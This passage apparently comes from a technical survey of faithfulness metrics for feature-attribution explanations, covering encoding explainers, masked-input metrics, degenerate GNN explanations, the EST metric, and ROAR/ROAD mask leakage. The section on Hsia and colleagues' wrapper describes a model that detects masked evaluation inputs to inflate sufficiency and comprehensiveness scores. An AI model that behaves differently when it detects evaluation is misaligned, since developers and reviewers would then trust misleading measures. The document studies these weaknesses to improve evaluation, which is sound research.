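In marginal encoding, the explainer uses a control-flow feature to decide what to show but leaves that feature out of the explanation, as in the coin example and the case of troponin and chest pain. Puli and colleagues also built an image version from photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has a coloured area and two animal photographs, one above the other, and the colour determines which photograph sets the label. An explainer that shows only the photograph that sets the label is encoding, because its choice reveals the colour.

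All three forms arise because the selection varies with features that the explainer does not show, and those features carry information about the label. Puli and colleagues checked this on simulated data with five coins, using one explainer of each form. Decision trees given only the shown value correctly predicted whether the explainer had selected that feature only 51 to 61 percent of the time. The distribution of the label also differed depending on whether the explainer had selected the feature, so all three explainers met both conditions.

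### "What you see is what you get"

If an explainer does not encode, then for practically every explanation it produces,

P(y | explanation) = P(y | x_v).

Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. It means a reader can interpret the shown values without knowing how the explainer chose them. Suppose an explainer highlights a patient's temperature and heart rate. A clinician could look up every past patient with the same two readings, including those for whom the explainer would have highlighted something else. If the explainer does not encode, the share of those patients who had the disease is this patient's probability of having it, given the explanation.

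With an encoding explainer, the same lookup gives the wrong answer. In the coin example, it gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Comparing cases can be just as misleading. In a version of the example where y always copies the chosen coin, two inputs can both have a = 0 and b = 1 and differ only in c. The explanation is b = 1 and the label is 1 when c is 0, but the explanation is a = 0 and the label is 0 when c is 1. A reader can't tell why the explanation and label changed, because a and b are the same in both inputs and the explainer never shows c.

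Puli and colleagues also state the property more strongly, writing that non-encoding explanations contain all the informative features used to produce them. This does not quite follow from the definition. Suppose an explainer tosses a fourth coin, d, and shows a if c and d differ and b if they match. It uses c, which is informative, but never shows it. Because the toss hides the value of c, the selection reveals nothing about the label, so the explainer does not encode. The case is contrived and doesn't affect the equation, which is the part that protects the reader.

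The property also does not guarantee that the hidden features are irrelevant. An explainer that always shows only feature a does not encode, yet b and c still matter. To conclude that nothing important is missing, the shown values must also predict the label as well as the full input does.

### Short explanations that help but encode

In the coin example, the encoding explanation is arguably the most helpful one that fits in a single feature. Someone who knows nothing about the code and guesses that y equals the shown coin will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if the explainer always shows a. The encoding explainer points to the coin that matters for each input, but under the definition, it is still a failure.

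The objection has some merit if people only need to predict the label. It is much weaker if they want to know what the label depends on, because they would never learn about c. They would also misjudge their own accuracy, since the shown value justifies only 70 percent confidence. Showing c as well fixes this in this example, but it doubles the length of the explanation.

A strict limit on length can therefore cause encoding even without joint training. REAL-X reliably found the control-flow feature when it could keep several features. But when Puli's team let it keep only one on simulated data, its selections matched marginal encoding on at least 80 percent of inputs. On the cat and dog images, where it could keep one of four patches, they matched on every input. A control-flow feature is often of little use without the feature it points to, so when REAL-X can keep only one of the two, it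 does better to keep the feature pointed to.

### Other ways to formalise the problem

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes a similar idea for text, called trivial patterns, which predict the label only among the words that a generator selects. In one example, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, the entire rationale for a positive judgement of a beer's appearance is a full stop. The remedy is to train an attacker to search for text that misleads the predictor, then teach the predictor that this text is uninformative.

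This formulation is narrower than the one by Puli and colleagues. It covers selections of features that don't predict y on their own, as in position-based encoding, but not the coin example, where a does predict y and the selection adds to that prediction.

The paper's experimental evidence is also hard to interpret. A generator that had no incentive to be accurate selected about 10 percent of each beer review. A new predictor trained on these fragments reached roughly 95 percent accuracy, while a classifier trained on full reviews reached about 58 percent on the same fragments. But the new predictor did much worse on reviews outside its training set, so it may largely have memorised the fragments. The definition concerns the whole population of inputs, so a pattern that exists only in the training sample would not count as encoding.

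Ellinson and colleagues prove that the best selector under L2X's training objective can differ from the best selector for its real goal, finding features whose values predict the label. This happens when the label depends only on which range a feature's value falls in, as the café's profit depends only on the temperature range. Their proof covers more cases than the one by Jethani and colleagues, including numerical labels.

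Their minimum rate for missing such a feature comes from a proof that a certain selector and predictor exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. If 60 percent of days are warm, some selector and predictor together beat the intended solution while hiding the temperature on all of those days. Training may fail to find that pair, or may find a different code that hides the temperature even more often.

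### What the definition leaves out

Whether an explainer encodes depends on whether y stands for the real label or for a model's output. Suppose a model ignores c and copies a with probability 0.9 on every input. An explainer that shows a or b depending on c still encodes with respect to the real label, but not with respect to the model's output, because c has no effect on the model. Puli and colleagues allow either choice, so anyone who reports that an explainer encodes has to specify which one they tested.

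The definition applies to sets of features, not to graded scores shown as a heat map. If the whole image stays visible under the heat map, x_v is the entire input. The scores were computed from that input, so they add no information to it, and the heat map cannot count as encoding. Yet people tend to look at the bright regions and ignore the rest. The definition is therefore useful for heat maps only after someone sets a cut-off for which features count as selected, and the choice of cut-off may change whether the explanation counts as encoding.

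Graded scores can lead to encoding. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built small datasets from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, and added inputs that had no effect on the label. They focused on networks that solved these tasks perfectly and applied 12 attribution methods to them. They then masked the low-scoring inputs, trained new networks on what was left, and looked for cases where the relevant inputs were identical after masking but the new network still correctly assigned different classes. The network could have distinguished these cases only by using the irrelevant inputs.

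Five of the methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, rarely caused this on the simpler tasks. On the hardest task, an XOR of inputs with four possible values, every method caused it consistently. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the order of the scores carries information about the class, though they could not establish why. Their test used cut-offs, so it is stronger evidence about masks made from scores than about the scores themselves.

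The definition also assumes that the explainer sees only the input, so it excludes methods that receive the true label. Puli and colleagues leave an extension to label leakage for future work. The definition does not cover written explanations either, because they can contain words that are not in the input. For example, Puli and colleagues imagine asking a model who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. A written explanation can add that the year was 2024, whereas a selection can only repeat parts of the question. Such text can still give away the answer, but there is no selected set v whose values we could hold fixed to measure how much.

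## Metrics that mask the input and reuse the same model

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, insertion and deletion all test the model people want to explain, but they test it on masked inputs, which are out-of-distribution.

### Why a masked input is hard to interpret

Training a model on complete reviews does not constrain how it responds to a review with nine-tenths of its words missing. The usual objection to masking is therefore that the model's confidence may fall either because it lost information it needed or because the input is unlike the reviews it was trained on.

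*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this objection is too weak. For a single trained model, the fall clearly happened because the experimenter replaced some features. We could ask how the model would have responded if masked inputs had been familiar, but a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model.

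Their own objection concerns what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence, which should depend on the training data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on its random initial weights and on technical settings that nobody meant to be part of the explanation.

Suppose developers train BERT, a widely used language model, to classify single words as positive or negative. They measure a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder for a missing word and recording the change in output. The placeholder never occurs in these training examples, so the model's response to it depends largely on the starting weights and settings. Two equally accurate classifiers could both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, while one gives the placeholder 0.5 and the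 other 0.9. The importance of "excellent" would then be 0.45 in the first classifier and 0.05 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

Some ways of removing words reduce a model's accuracy more than others. Hase's team removed random words from two text datasets in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost, assuming that the loss is smaller when the altered text is closer to what the model saw in training. Accuracy fell least when the team replaced the words with a placeholder token or blocked the model's attention to them. On one dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when the words were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with the placeholder.

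Surprisingly, filling the gaps with likely words from a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. But accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because if a language model fills a gap with "terrible", the sentence may look normal yet now support a different label.

The team's remedy is to train the model on masked inputs too. For each training text, they added a copy with only 5 to 50 percent of its words visible and kept the original label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. It raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared. Because the remedy has to be part of the model's training, it cannot help someone explain a model already in use. The team also cannot guarantee that it removes all influence of the starting weights.

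### A wrapper that raises both scores

Hsia and colleagues exploit masked text with a program that wraps an existing model. They start with a trained model and an attribution method, and treat the top-scored 10 percent of the words in each text as the explanation. From every training text, they make one version that contains only the explanation and another that contains everything else. They then train a detector, also based on BERT, to tell the original texts and the two masked versions apart. For a masked version, the detector must also identify the class that the model predicted for the full text. With two classes, it has five cases to distinguish: an original text, and each of the two masked versions for each class.

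The wrapper acts on the detector's answer:

- For an original text, it returns the original model's output.
- For an explanation of class y, it gives y a probability of 1.
- For a text without its explanation of class y, it gives y a probability of 0 and gives some other class a probability of 1.

These outputs are the best possible for both scores. When we add the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the confidence in the full input cancels out:

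sufficiency + comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x_v) − f(ŷ | x∖v)

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when the model is certain of the class given the explanation and assigns that class zero probability without it, which is how the wrapper responds if the detector makes no mistakes. The sum also depends little on how the model responds to unmasked inputs. The full input determines the predicted class and the selected words, but the model's confidence in that prediction has no effect.

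Hsia's team tested the wrapper on datasets from the ERASER benchmark. The table shows the results for Movies, a set of film reviews. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The random explanations highlight words without using the model.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | with wrapper | Sufficiency | with wrapper | Sum | with wrapper |
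|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The wrapper raises attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlighted words or the predictions for the full reviews. Random explanations with the wrapper reach a sum of 0.77, about twice the best result without it.

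The 0.77 may be a copying error, because the paper reports exactly the same numbers for random explanations on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. These numbers also fit badly with the rest of the Movies results. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the model's confidence in the full text, so attention's 0.89 implies an average confidence of at least about 0.89. Sufficiency can then be at most about 0.11, but the reported score for random explanations is 0.12. The numbers do fit BoolQ, where the best sum without the wrapper was 0.16. The conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful row, because random explanations with the wrapper also reached 0.47 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset where no method without it exceeded 0.11.

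On Movies, nearly all of the improvement was in comprehensiveness. The original model was still 77.7 percent confident on average after losing the highlighted words, so the wrapper had plenty of room to lower that confidence. Given only the highlighted words, the original model was already 85.8 percent confident, which left little room to raise it. On BoolQ, both scores rose, and LIME's sum went from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00, even though the model was a weak classifier. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 58.4 out of 100.

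The detector identified the right case 99.8 percent of the time for LIME on BoolQ, but only 85 to 94 percent of the time on Movies. Its mistakes explain most of the shortfall from 1. On some datasets, it also mistook original texts for masked ones, which changed a few of the model's predictions on those texts. With attention on MultiRC, for example, the F1 score fell from 71.4 to 70.3.

The wrapper leaves explanations unchanged only if the attribution method uses the original model. Attention always does, because the original model still processes the full text. LIME queries a model on versions of the text with words removed, so if someone ran it on the wrapped model, some of those queries could trigger the wrapper and change the explanation.

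### If the benchmark fixes the model

A benchmark's organisers could exclude the wrapper by publishing one model and asking participants to submit only the highlighted words. Replacing the model would then break the rules. This is a good way to stop participants from using the wrapper to climb a leaderboard, and anyone who compares attribution methods on a single model they trust can ignore the attack.

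Holding the model fixed does not make scores comparable between models, however. On Movies, two models with the same predictions for full reviews and the same highlighted words had sums of 0.07 and 0.80. If a developer reports that a new model has more faithful explanations than an old one, the difference may come entirely from how the two models respond to missing words. This can happen without cheating, because that response depends partly on chance during training.

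An explainer can also exploit a fixed model's odd responses. Hase's team compared attribution methods with random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only the team's own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search. It starts from several random selections and keeps any small change that improves the score.

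The team ran the same searches on ordinary models and on models also trained on masked copies of the inputs. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, random search found selections that gave the ordinary models 1.5 points more confidence than the full input did. For the models trained with masked copies, the best selections it found gave 15.4 points less confidence than the full input. The ordinary models therefore seem to have assigned high confidence to fragments that did not justify it, and the search found those fragments. Sufficiency changed much less on the other four datasets in the main comparison.

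Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, by as much as 24.2 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues take this as further evidence that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to find. But a model that has learned to predict from a few words should also lose less confidence when words are removed, so comprehensiveness could fall even if the ordinary models' larger drops in confidence were genuine. This explanation doesn't work for sufficiency on SNLI, because practice with fragments should have helped the model predict from them.

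Hase and colleagues accept searching for the highest-scoring explanation once a model has trained on masked inputs. Hsia and colleagues also accept optimising a benchmark's metric within the rules, because benchmarks exist to encourage this. But they object that higher scores on these metrics need not mean better explanations, and that making masked inputs familiar to the model gives no positive reason to think the scores measure the right thing.

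One of Hase's own results supports this caution. In the Evidence Inference dataset, models predict what a clinical trial report shows about a treatment. Parallel local search found fragments that made even the models trained on masked inputs 20.3 points more confident than the full report did. The search probably picked the evidence for the predicted answer and left out the evidence against it, much as class-dependent explainers do, and training on masked inputs does not prevent this.

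### Graph networks that explain themselves

Some models output an explanation with every prediction, so a benchmark cannot hold the model fixed and vary the explainer. Graph neural networks of this kind are common in research on molecules, where the atoms are the nodes of a graph and the chemical bonds are its edges. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with two parts. An extractor reads the whole graph and selects a small subgraph as the explanation. A classifier then predicts the label from the subgraph alone.

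The extractor receives the whole graph, so it can encode the label in the explanation, just as L2X's selector does. The explanation can therefore be unfaithful even though it is the classifier's only input.

Azzolin's team illustrate this with graphs that contain varying numbers of red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they contain no information about the label. A network can still classify every graph correctly as follows:

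- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the green node if the graph is negative and the violet node if it is positive.
- The classifier predicts "negative" when it receives the green node and "positive" when it receives the violet one.

The network would work just as well with the two colours swapped, so the explanation doesn't show how the network reached the label. But a reader would conclude from the explanations that green nodes make a graph negative. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

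They prove that this solution can have the lowest possible average loss for five published network designs. SMGNN, one of the simplest, has a loss with three parts. The first penalises wrong predictions. The second discourages large explanations and equals λ/n times the sum of the relevance scores, where n is the number of nodes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third discourages scores between 0 and 1. In the colour example, every prediction is correct, so the first part is zero. One node has a relevance score of 1 and the rest have 0, so the second part is λ/n and the third is zero. An explanation must contain at least one node, so no other solution can have a lower loss. An explanation that showed all the nodes the network had counted would usually be much larger, so its penalty would be higher.

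The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that relevance scores are all-or-nothing, and that every graph contains a suitable node for each class. A second proof relaxes the last assumption by allowing codes of larger subgraphs, which need not appear in every graph. If these subgraphs are no larger than the real explanation, using them gives an equal or lower loss. The penalty that keeps explanations short can therefore favour a meaningless atom over the group of atoms that determines a molecule's behaviour. As with L2X, however, training may not reach such a solution.

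Training on masked copies would not be a simple fix here. Azzolin and colleagues point out that removing random nodes can change the correct label in a counting task. A positive graph with five blue nodes and four red ones becomes negative if it loses two blue nodes, so a masked copy that kept the original label would train the network on a wrong answer.

### How faithfulness metrics miss the code

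Azzolin's team trained networks to produce degenerate explanations so that they could test metrics on explanations they knew to be unfaithful. They used the coloured graphs, handwritten digits converted to graphs, molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and short texts labelled by sentiment. They tested SMGNN and two other designs, GSAT and DIR.

Each metric alters the graph and runs the network again. A sufficiency metric alters the part outside the explanation and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes. A necessity metric alters the explanation itself and rejects it if the prediction stays the same. Since all the explanations were unfaithful by design, a good metric should reject as many as possible. The table shows the range of rejection rates across the three designs. The last row is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), a new metric the team proposed.

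| What the metric does | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Removes only the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Swaps the rest for part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Removes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

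The coloured graphs show why the older metrics fail. When a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, the explanation is the green node. Removing edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes, so the extractor selects the green node again and the prediction stays the same. Swapping the rest of the graph doesn't change the prediction either, because this metric takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, which has at least as many red nodes as blue ones.

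Keeping only the green node leaves zero red and zero blue nodes. The network classifies this tie as negative, so the prediction again stays the same. The green node therefore counts as sufficient under the metric.

Necessity metrics don't solve the problem. Removing the green node deprives the classifier of its code and makes its prediction uncertain, so the explanation counts as necessary. In a sense it is, because the classifier needs the code, but the same would be true of any code, however irrelevant the selected nodes were. In this example, the green node passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, so requiring both gives no protection.

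The extractor also runs again on each altered graph and may select something different, so a changed prediction can come from either the extractor or the part of the network that makes the prediction. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the selection changes when a network receives its own explanation as input.

A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that a metric works, because the metric could reject nearly everything. Azzolin's team checked for this with networks it had trained to include all the relevant information in the explanation. For a coloured graph with a red majority, for example, the explanation contained every red node, so no change to the blue nodes already in the graph could make them the majority. The metric that swaps the rest of the graph still rejected 76 to 93 percent of these explanations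 on the coloured graphs and 35 to 86 percent on the digits. Its 99 percent rejection rate on the unfaithful digit explanations is therefore much weaker evidence that it works than it appears.

### A stricter test of sufficiency

Each of the older sufficiency metrics makes one kind of change, and a degenerate explanation can survive that change. EST allows the removal of any combination of nodes and edges outside the explanation. For a graph G with explanation R, it is

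EST(R, G) = the largest value of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

where f is the whole network and d measures how far apart two predictions are. A value near zero means that the explanation is enough to hold the prediction in place whatever happens to the rest of the graph.

Suppose a graph has six red nodes, four blue nodes and one green node, and the explanation is the green node. One partial graph keeps the green node and all four blue nodes but only three of the red ones. The network's prediction changes to "positive", so the green node was not sufficient for the original prediction.

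Trying every partial graph would take too long, so the team sampled 50 per explanation. Each node outside the explanation had a 50% chance of being kept, and so did each remaining edge outside it. EST then takes the largest change in the prediction, because an average would hide the problem if only a few of the 50 partial graphs changed the prediction.

EST rejected about half of the degenerate explanations on the coloured graphs, where some of the older metrics rejected almost none. It probably missed the rest because randomly removing nodes rarely overturns a large majority. If a graph has 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, removing about half of each still leaves far more red nodes. With more samples, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on the coloured graphs rose to about 65 percent, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17 percent.

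EST also rejected few of the explanations that contained all the relevant information, 1 percent on the coloured graphs and between 1 and 7 percent on the digits. This check covered only these two datasets, where the relevant features were known, so we don't know how often EST would reject a good explanation of a molecule.

The doubt about molecules matters because EST also masks inputs. A coloured graph with some nodes missing is still a reasonable coloured graph with a correct label, so it makes sense to test the network on it. But a molecule that has lost half its atoms may not be a molecule at all, and the prediction may change only because the input is strange. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to pass an unfaithful explanation than to reject a faithful one.

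A variant of Hsia's wrapper could in principle defeat EST by holding the prediction constant whenever it detects missing nodes. Detecting them would be difficult in the coloured graphs, where partial graphs look much like complete ones, and easier in molecules.

EST also has a limitation unrelated to masking, which is that it does not penalize irrelevant material. An explanation that contains everything relevant will pass regardless of what else it contains. The whole graph always passes, because nothing is left outside it to remove. A low EST value is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the explanation's length.

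### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs with their usual loss functions, without encouraging any particular explanation. DIR failed to learn two of the four tasks. The table shows how many explanations EST rejected in the remaining ten cases.

| Design | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 59% | 2% | 65% | 0% |
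| DIR | 70% | – | – | 50% |
| SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | 75% | 4% |

In seven of the ten cases, EST rejected about half or more of the explanations. Some of them were clear examples of a code. On the digits, SMGNN was 86.8 percent accurate while its explanations highlighted background pixels. In one sentiment run, DIR consistently selected commas and full stops for negative texts, and often words such as "the" and "of" for positive ones.

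In one run on the coloured graphs, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. EST rejected 99 percent of the explanations for the negative graphs, while the metric that keeps only the explanation rejected none.

Some rejected explanations were not codes. In one run on the coloured graphs, GSAT typically selected a single red node for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive ones. These nodes are relevant, but the network must have counted many others to find the majority. EST rejected 58.7 percent of these explanations because they left out too much, while the metric that removes edges rejected none. On the molecules, the explanations tended to highlight common atoms such as carbon, which reveal little on their own, but the team could not tell by inspection whether these explanations were faithful.

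The three low rates also have different causes. GSAT found the digits and included some background around them, and SMGNN selected emotional words in the sentiment texts. GSAT's rate on the sentiment texts was zero only because it highlighted the entire text.

These results show that degenerate explanations can arise without any manipulation, but not how common such explanations are in practice, because the team chose settings that encouraged short explanations as long as accuracy did not suffer much. They reduced the share of nodes that DIR could keep from 50 to 1 percent on the coloured graphs and from 60 to 10 percent on the sentiment texts. Accuracy fell by only about two points in each case, so the usual check for explanations that are too short would have raised little concern.

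## Metrics that retrain a model after removing features

A model may handle masked images badly because it never trained on any. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019, which addresses this by training a new model on masked images. Many researchers have since used it to compare attribution methods. Because the new model has seen gaps in every training image, low accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information about the class, not just that the images look strange.

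### The procedure

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, set out ROAR as an algorithm with these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original training images.
2. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image, for the class that the classifier predicts.
3. Choose a share of pixels to remove, such as 10 percent. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed value, such as zero.
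4. Train a new classifier on the altered training images, with their original labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other shares, such as 30 and 50 percent.

Low accuracy counts as good, because it suggests that the attribution method found the pixels that identify the class. Keep-and-retrain instead removes the lowest-scoring pixels, and high accuracy counts as good.

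The retrained model may not use the same features as the original one. Suppose the original model recognises a bird by its beak, although the wings would do just as well. An accurate attribution highlights the beak, but a model retrained without the beak learns to use the wings, and its accuracy stays high. According to Song and colleagues, ROAR's designers recognised that redundant features could cause this problem but did not observe it.

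### How the shape of a gap reveals the class

Retraining also creates a shortcut that the original model could not have used. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the new model can learn the class from the shape of the removed region, which is mask leakage. Let x′ be the altered image, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and y the class. With I for mutual information, their analysis rests on the identity

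I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′).

The left-hand side, the evaluation outcome, is all the information the altered image carries about the class, and it limits how accurate the new model can be. With two equally common classes, the best possible classifier is right 50 percent of the time if the outcome is 0 bits, 75 to 89 percent if it is half a bit, and 100 percent if it is 1 bit.

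Rong and colleagues name the three terms on the right:

- **Feature information**, I(x′; y | M), is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask.
- **Mask information**, I(M; y), is what the mask reveals on its own.
- **The mitigator**, I(M; y | x′), is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

We can compute the total information that x′ and M provide about y in two orders. Starting with the image gives I(x′; y) + I(M; y | x′), and starting with the mask gives I(M; y) + I(x′; y | M). Setting these two sums equal gives the identity.

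In their example, a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Both positions are equally common, the background is the same in both classes, and the attribution method highlights exactly the object. ROAR replaces the object with zeros, which leaves a black region in its place. The new model can learn that a black region on the left means "left", so its accuracy stays at 100 percent and an excellent explanation gets the worst possible score.

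The result would be different if the gap blended perfectly into the background:

| Filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Matching background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The mask reveals the class in both rows. With black filling, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the mitigator is zero and cancels none of the leak. When the filling matches the background, the image no longer shows where the gap was. The mask would then add information that the image lacks, and the mitigator cancels the leak in full.

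The identity explains how the leak enters, but its first term, feature information, is not always the quantity that the metric should estimate, although Rong and colleagues describe it that way. A bad explainer might always highlight the empty half of the image. ROAR would then remove that half and leave the object untouched. Feature information would still be zero, because the mask already gives away the class, so a metric that measured only this term would give a useless explanation the best score.

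In keep-and-retrain, the same leak raises scores instead of lowering them. Rong's team give the example of an explainer that blanks out pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained model can predict the class from the position of the blank area. Because high accuracy counts as good here, a meaningless explanation gets the best possible score.

The team then measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three variants of each. They trained a network only on the masks, not the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad, a variant of integrated gradients that averages the attributions over noisy copies of an image, this network was almost 80 percent accurate, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full photographs. When the filling was a fixed value, a second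 small network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

### ROAD: a less visible filling and no retraining

Rong's team propose remove-and-debias (ROAD), which makes two changes to ROAR. The first is a new imputation rule, noisy linear imputation, which treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the exact averages.

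The second change is to run the original model on the filled images without retraining. ROAD therefore tests the model that people want to explain, which makes it closer to deletion than to ROAR. The table shows why the filling matters in both cases. It gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest.

| Filling | Original model | Retrained model |
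|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Noisy linear | 45.6% | 67.5% |

When the missing pixels are filled with a fixed value, the original model does little better than guessing among ten classes, probably because the images are so unlike its training images. The retrained model is 75 percent accurate, about the same as when only 10 percent of the pixels were missing. Noisy linear imputation narrows the gap between the two models to 22 points, so the filled images are still unlike the original model's training images. The retrained model's accuracy is also still high, at 67.5 percent, so either the remaining pixels hold a lot of information about the class or some of the leak remains.

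Rong and colleagues judge ROAD mainly by whether it ranks attribution methods consistently. They compare rankings from removing the most important pixels first with rankings from removing the least important first. They also compare rankings with and without retraining. In the table, 1 means the eight methods are ranked identically and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed value | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed value | Food-101, noisy linear |
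|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Mask leakage may explain much of the disagreement between the two removal orders when fixed values replace the removed pixels. Among integrated gradients and its three variants, SmoothGrad ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were. Its masks revealed the class almost as well as the photographs did. This leakage raises accuracy under both orders, which hurts a method's score when the most important pixels are removed first and helps it when the least important are. With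 noisy linear imputation, SmoothGrad ranked best under both orders.

For both datasets, the last two rows support skipping retraining. The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is weaker. On Food-101, a set of larger photographs of food, ROAD's two rankings were unrelated (−0.03), and replacing removed pixels with a fixed value produced more agreement (0.32). Rong's team point out that the methods' scores on this dataset were often so close that small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Agreement is also only indirect evidence of quality, since both rankings could be wrong.

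Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD on the same hardware, a reduction of about 99 percent. Almost all of the time is saved because ROAD doesn't train a new model for each share of removed pixels.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAD works only on images, because its imputation relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. In a table of patient records, averaging age and blood pressure would not give a sensible estimate of the lab value in the next column.

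### Smoother maps score better

Song and colleagues found a problem that remains even when the gaps are hard to see. They start from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without looking at the image or the model again therefore cannot add information about the model, yet it can improve the map's ROAR score.

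They prove this with an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are independent coin flips. The label always equals x₁. Suppose an explainer highlights x₁ for one model and x₂ for another. For the second model, ROAR removes x₂ and leaves x₁, so a retrained model is 100 percent accurate and the explanation gets the worst score. Now suppose someone processes the maps so that x₁ always scores slightly higher than x₂. The two models' maps are then identical and contain no information about which model they explain. But ROAR now removes x₁ for both, accuracy drops to 50 percent, and both maps get the best possible score.

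The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird). Song's team processed nine maps per dataset, once with a Gaussian filter, which blurs the map, and once with max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in its immediate neighbourhood. They compared each processed map with the original at three shares of removed pixels, making 81 comparisons for each filter. The table shows how often the processed map scored better.

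| Metric | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The improvements were largest on the bird photographs, and some were small. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps have such low resolution that further blurring changes little.

The filters turn scattered dots into connected patches, and removing a patch destroys more of an image than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with two kinds of random removal, neither of which used a model. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

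| Share of pixels removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle scores far better under ROAR than random pixels do, although both are worthless as explanations. When the removed pixels are scattered, the surrounding pixels still show roughly what was there, but a rectangle can hide an entire object, such as a bird.

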